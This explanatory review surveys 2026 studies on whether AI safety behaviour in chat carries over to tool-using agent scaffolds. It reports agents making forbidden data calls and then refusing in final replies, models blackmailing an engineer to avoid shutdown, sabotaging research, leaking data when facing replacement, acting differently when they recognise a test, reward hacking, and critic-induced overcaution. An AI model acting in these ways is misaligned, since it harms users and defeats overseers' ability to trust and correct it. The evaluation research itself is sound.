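Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, directly tested whether refusals in chat predict safe actions. For each of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, they wrote matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for a minimal scaffold with tools that could, for example, change a student's grade. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for violations, such as requesting protected data or lacking a required approval. They tested five open-weight models as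 released, with no further training.

The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts. The last column follows from the study's published rates.

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
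| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models acted more safely on requests they had refused in chat, so a refusal is somewhat predictive of how a model will act. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was half as high on these requests. Qwen's was only slightly lower, and it still made an unsafe call on about half of them.

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the requests rather than the scaffold, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't.

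Command R's low rates are weak evidence that it behaves safely. It called a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, which suggests a general reluctance or inability to use them.

#### The effect of the system prompt

Cartagena and Teixeira found the same problem in stronger models (*Mind the GAP*, 2026). They gave six models tools in six regulated fields and asked for data the agents weren't allowed to use. They ran each scenario with three system prompts: a neutral one, one with an added reminder to check authorisation, and one with added encouragement to use the tools. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden call.

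| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Adding a few sentences to the system prompt changed the safe share by 21 to 57 points. Those sentences give the model new instructions, so the change isn't overfitting to surface form. Still, it means a safety score can depend heavily on text that the scaffold's developer writes.

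DeepSeek's odd improvement under encouragement came largely from using its tools less. The share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%.

Cartagena and Teixeira explain Claude's lead in a similar way. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. When they counted only runs with a call, the six models behaved safely in 11% to 24% of them. But this comparison may be unfair to Claude, because in most of the six fields any call to a data tool broke the rules. Making no call was often the right decision, so excluding runs without one removes many of the cases in which a model behaved well.

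The models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final reply. With the safety reminder, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. A model may have looked at the data and then decided not to share it, which is less harmful than passing it on. Even so, anyone who read only the final replies would have counted these runs as safe.

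In some runs, the scaffold blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' results. The models tried forbidden calls about as often as they did without these controls, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, private data appeared in their replies 6 to 31 percentage points less often. That protection comes from the scaffold, so a user who moves the model to a scaffold without these controls loses it.

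### The same safety questions in four setups

The largest controlled comparison is Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. It registered its main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers from six finished models. The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

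- In ReAct, the model could reason and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, and the first could then revise it.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

The table gives the share of safe answers without a scaffold and the change in points with each one. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

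| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the safe share by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because most questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts almost never included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions, this recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama's loss on those questions.

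The small average effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents. The scaffold called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which it did in about a quarter of the runs with usable records. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, much as it did without a scaffold. Even when it used a tool, it was answering a question and had no opportunity to do anything harmful.

Averages can also hide large opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus's rate of independent answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. A developer who tested only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

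A scaffold can also make a model too cautious. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while for others the correct answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on the "unknown" questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for bias may have led models to reject answers that the passage supported.

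The scoring method also affects the results. Gringras used another language model to judge refusals. A simpler program that looked for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Scaffolds often make replies longer and more hesitant, and scoring can wrongly count this change in style as a change in safety.

### Does safety training in chat carry over to agents?

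None of these comparisons shows what training contributed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of safety training, rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that the effects of RLHF may not extend to agents. They say that in this study, standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

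Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an agent can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Nearly all the RL environments that taught Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tool calls. According to the paper, this was enough for models that people used mainly in chat, but not for agents.

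Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, also tracks behaviour over the course of training in a scaled-down version of the process on a smaller model. Harmful behaviour in the agent tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off. The chat training didn't make the agent worse, but its benefits mostly failed to carry over. Anthropic thinks the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, partly drawn from science fiction about AI.

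#### Adding tools that the model never needs

The experiment most relevant to scaffolds used RL. The researchers started with environments in which a user made a harmful request, usually with no system prompt. They then made versions with different system prompts and tool definitions but the same user message. The tools were never useful for the request.

Mixing these versions into the training made behaviour improve faster in the agent tests. The longer account reports a substantial reduction in misalignment, while the shorter one calls the effect "small but significant". Just making the training prompts look more like an agent's helped, as we would expect if the form of the prompt was part of the problem. The experiment changed the tools and system prompts together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

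The model's name, which a scaffold's system prompt often sets, also affected behaviour. In a test where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the scenario called it Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had become partly attached to the Claude character. The model still misbehaved at a high rate when called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

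#### Better chat data can carry over

Chat-only training can also work well. The next experiments, most of which used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4, measured the average rate of harmful behaviour in three agent tests. Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

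They then tried ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on the larger set of 85 million, even though they contained no tool calls and Claude had no decision of its own to make. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. But without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, so what the conversations taught mattered more than the chat format.

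Another post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that, after a preparatory stage called model spec midtraining, fine-tuning on simple one-turn conversations could improve an agent's behaviour in a long task with tools. In that test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak confidential data. These results suggest that safety training doesn't always have to imitate the scaffold in which people will use the model.

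The successful advice data taught the model to reason about its choices. Deliberative alignment similarly trains a model to recall and think through written safety rules before it responds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, as finding that this training substantially reduces covert behaviour. They also cite it on models' growing awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it but differently in ordinary use, even in the same scaffold.

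#### Good results on a familiar test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For some models, that score is weak evidence of how they behave in other settings. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

Later work on Anthropic's blog again found concerning behaviour, this time in a wider range of simulated workplaces. These simulations changed the situation as well as the prompts and tools, so they can't show whether a new scaffold alone would have caused the failures. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

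### What can a test in one scaffold establish?

A success in one scaffold shows that the model can do the task, provided that the test didn't leak the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because another scaffold might have supplied a missing tool, more time or a familiar syntax. For a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, evaluators should therefore give the most weight to the best result in any scaffold they have tried.

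Safety tests have the same asymmetry. A harmful action in one scaffold shows that the model will sometimes behave that way, while good behaviour there doesn't rule out harm elsewhere. If s(H) is the success rate on a dangerous task in scaffold H and v(H) is the rate of harmful actions, then

greatest ability ≥ highest s(H) in any tested scaffold

greatest rate of harm ≥ highest v(H) in any tested scaffold.

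Both results are lower bounds, except that chance tends to inflate the highest of several scores. Testing in one scaffold can therefore make a model look safer and less capable than it would be in another.

The capability gap can be large. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with more. For this reason, METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. A model that scores low after little tuning may trail the leaders partly because of its scaffold.

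An agent with a perfect safety score may still sometimes act harmfully. If it does nothing harmful in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful actions is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful actions in a million uses. That limit applies only to the tested scaffold and to similar tasks. Establishing the same limit for each of five scaffolds would take 300 clean runs per scaffold, or 1,500 in total, unless the evaluator had good reason to think the rates were about the same.

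No developer can test every scaffold that customers might build. A company that ships a model only inside its own product can test that product, including its permission checks and blocked commands. A developer that offers the model through an API, or publishes its weights, can't count on those safeguards, so it needs to know how often the model attempts harmful actions without them, and whether that rate changes with different system prompts, tools and ways of handling history.

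Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking the tests with models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. If a test detects such a model in one scaffold but misses it in another, a clean result in the second scaffold is weak evidence that a model behaves safely there.

Safety results are especially misleading when the scaffold suits the model badly, because the model can do less and so has fewer chances to cause harm. Evaluators can check for this by including harmless tasks that require the same tools. If an agent completes 90% of the harmless tasks and makes no forbidden calls, its restraint is probably real. If it completes only 10%, it may be unable to use the tools, and it could behave differently in a scaffold it knows how to use.
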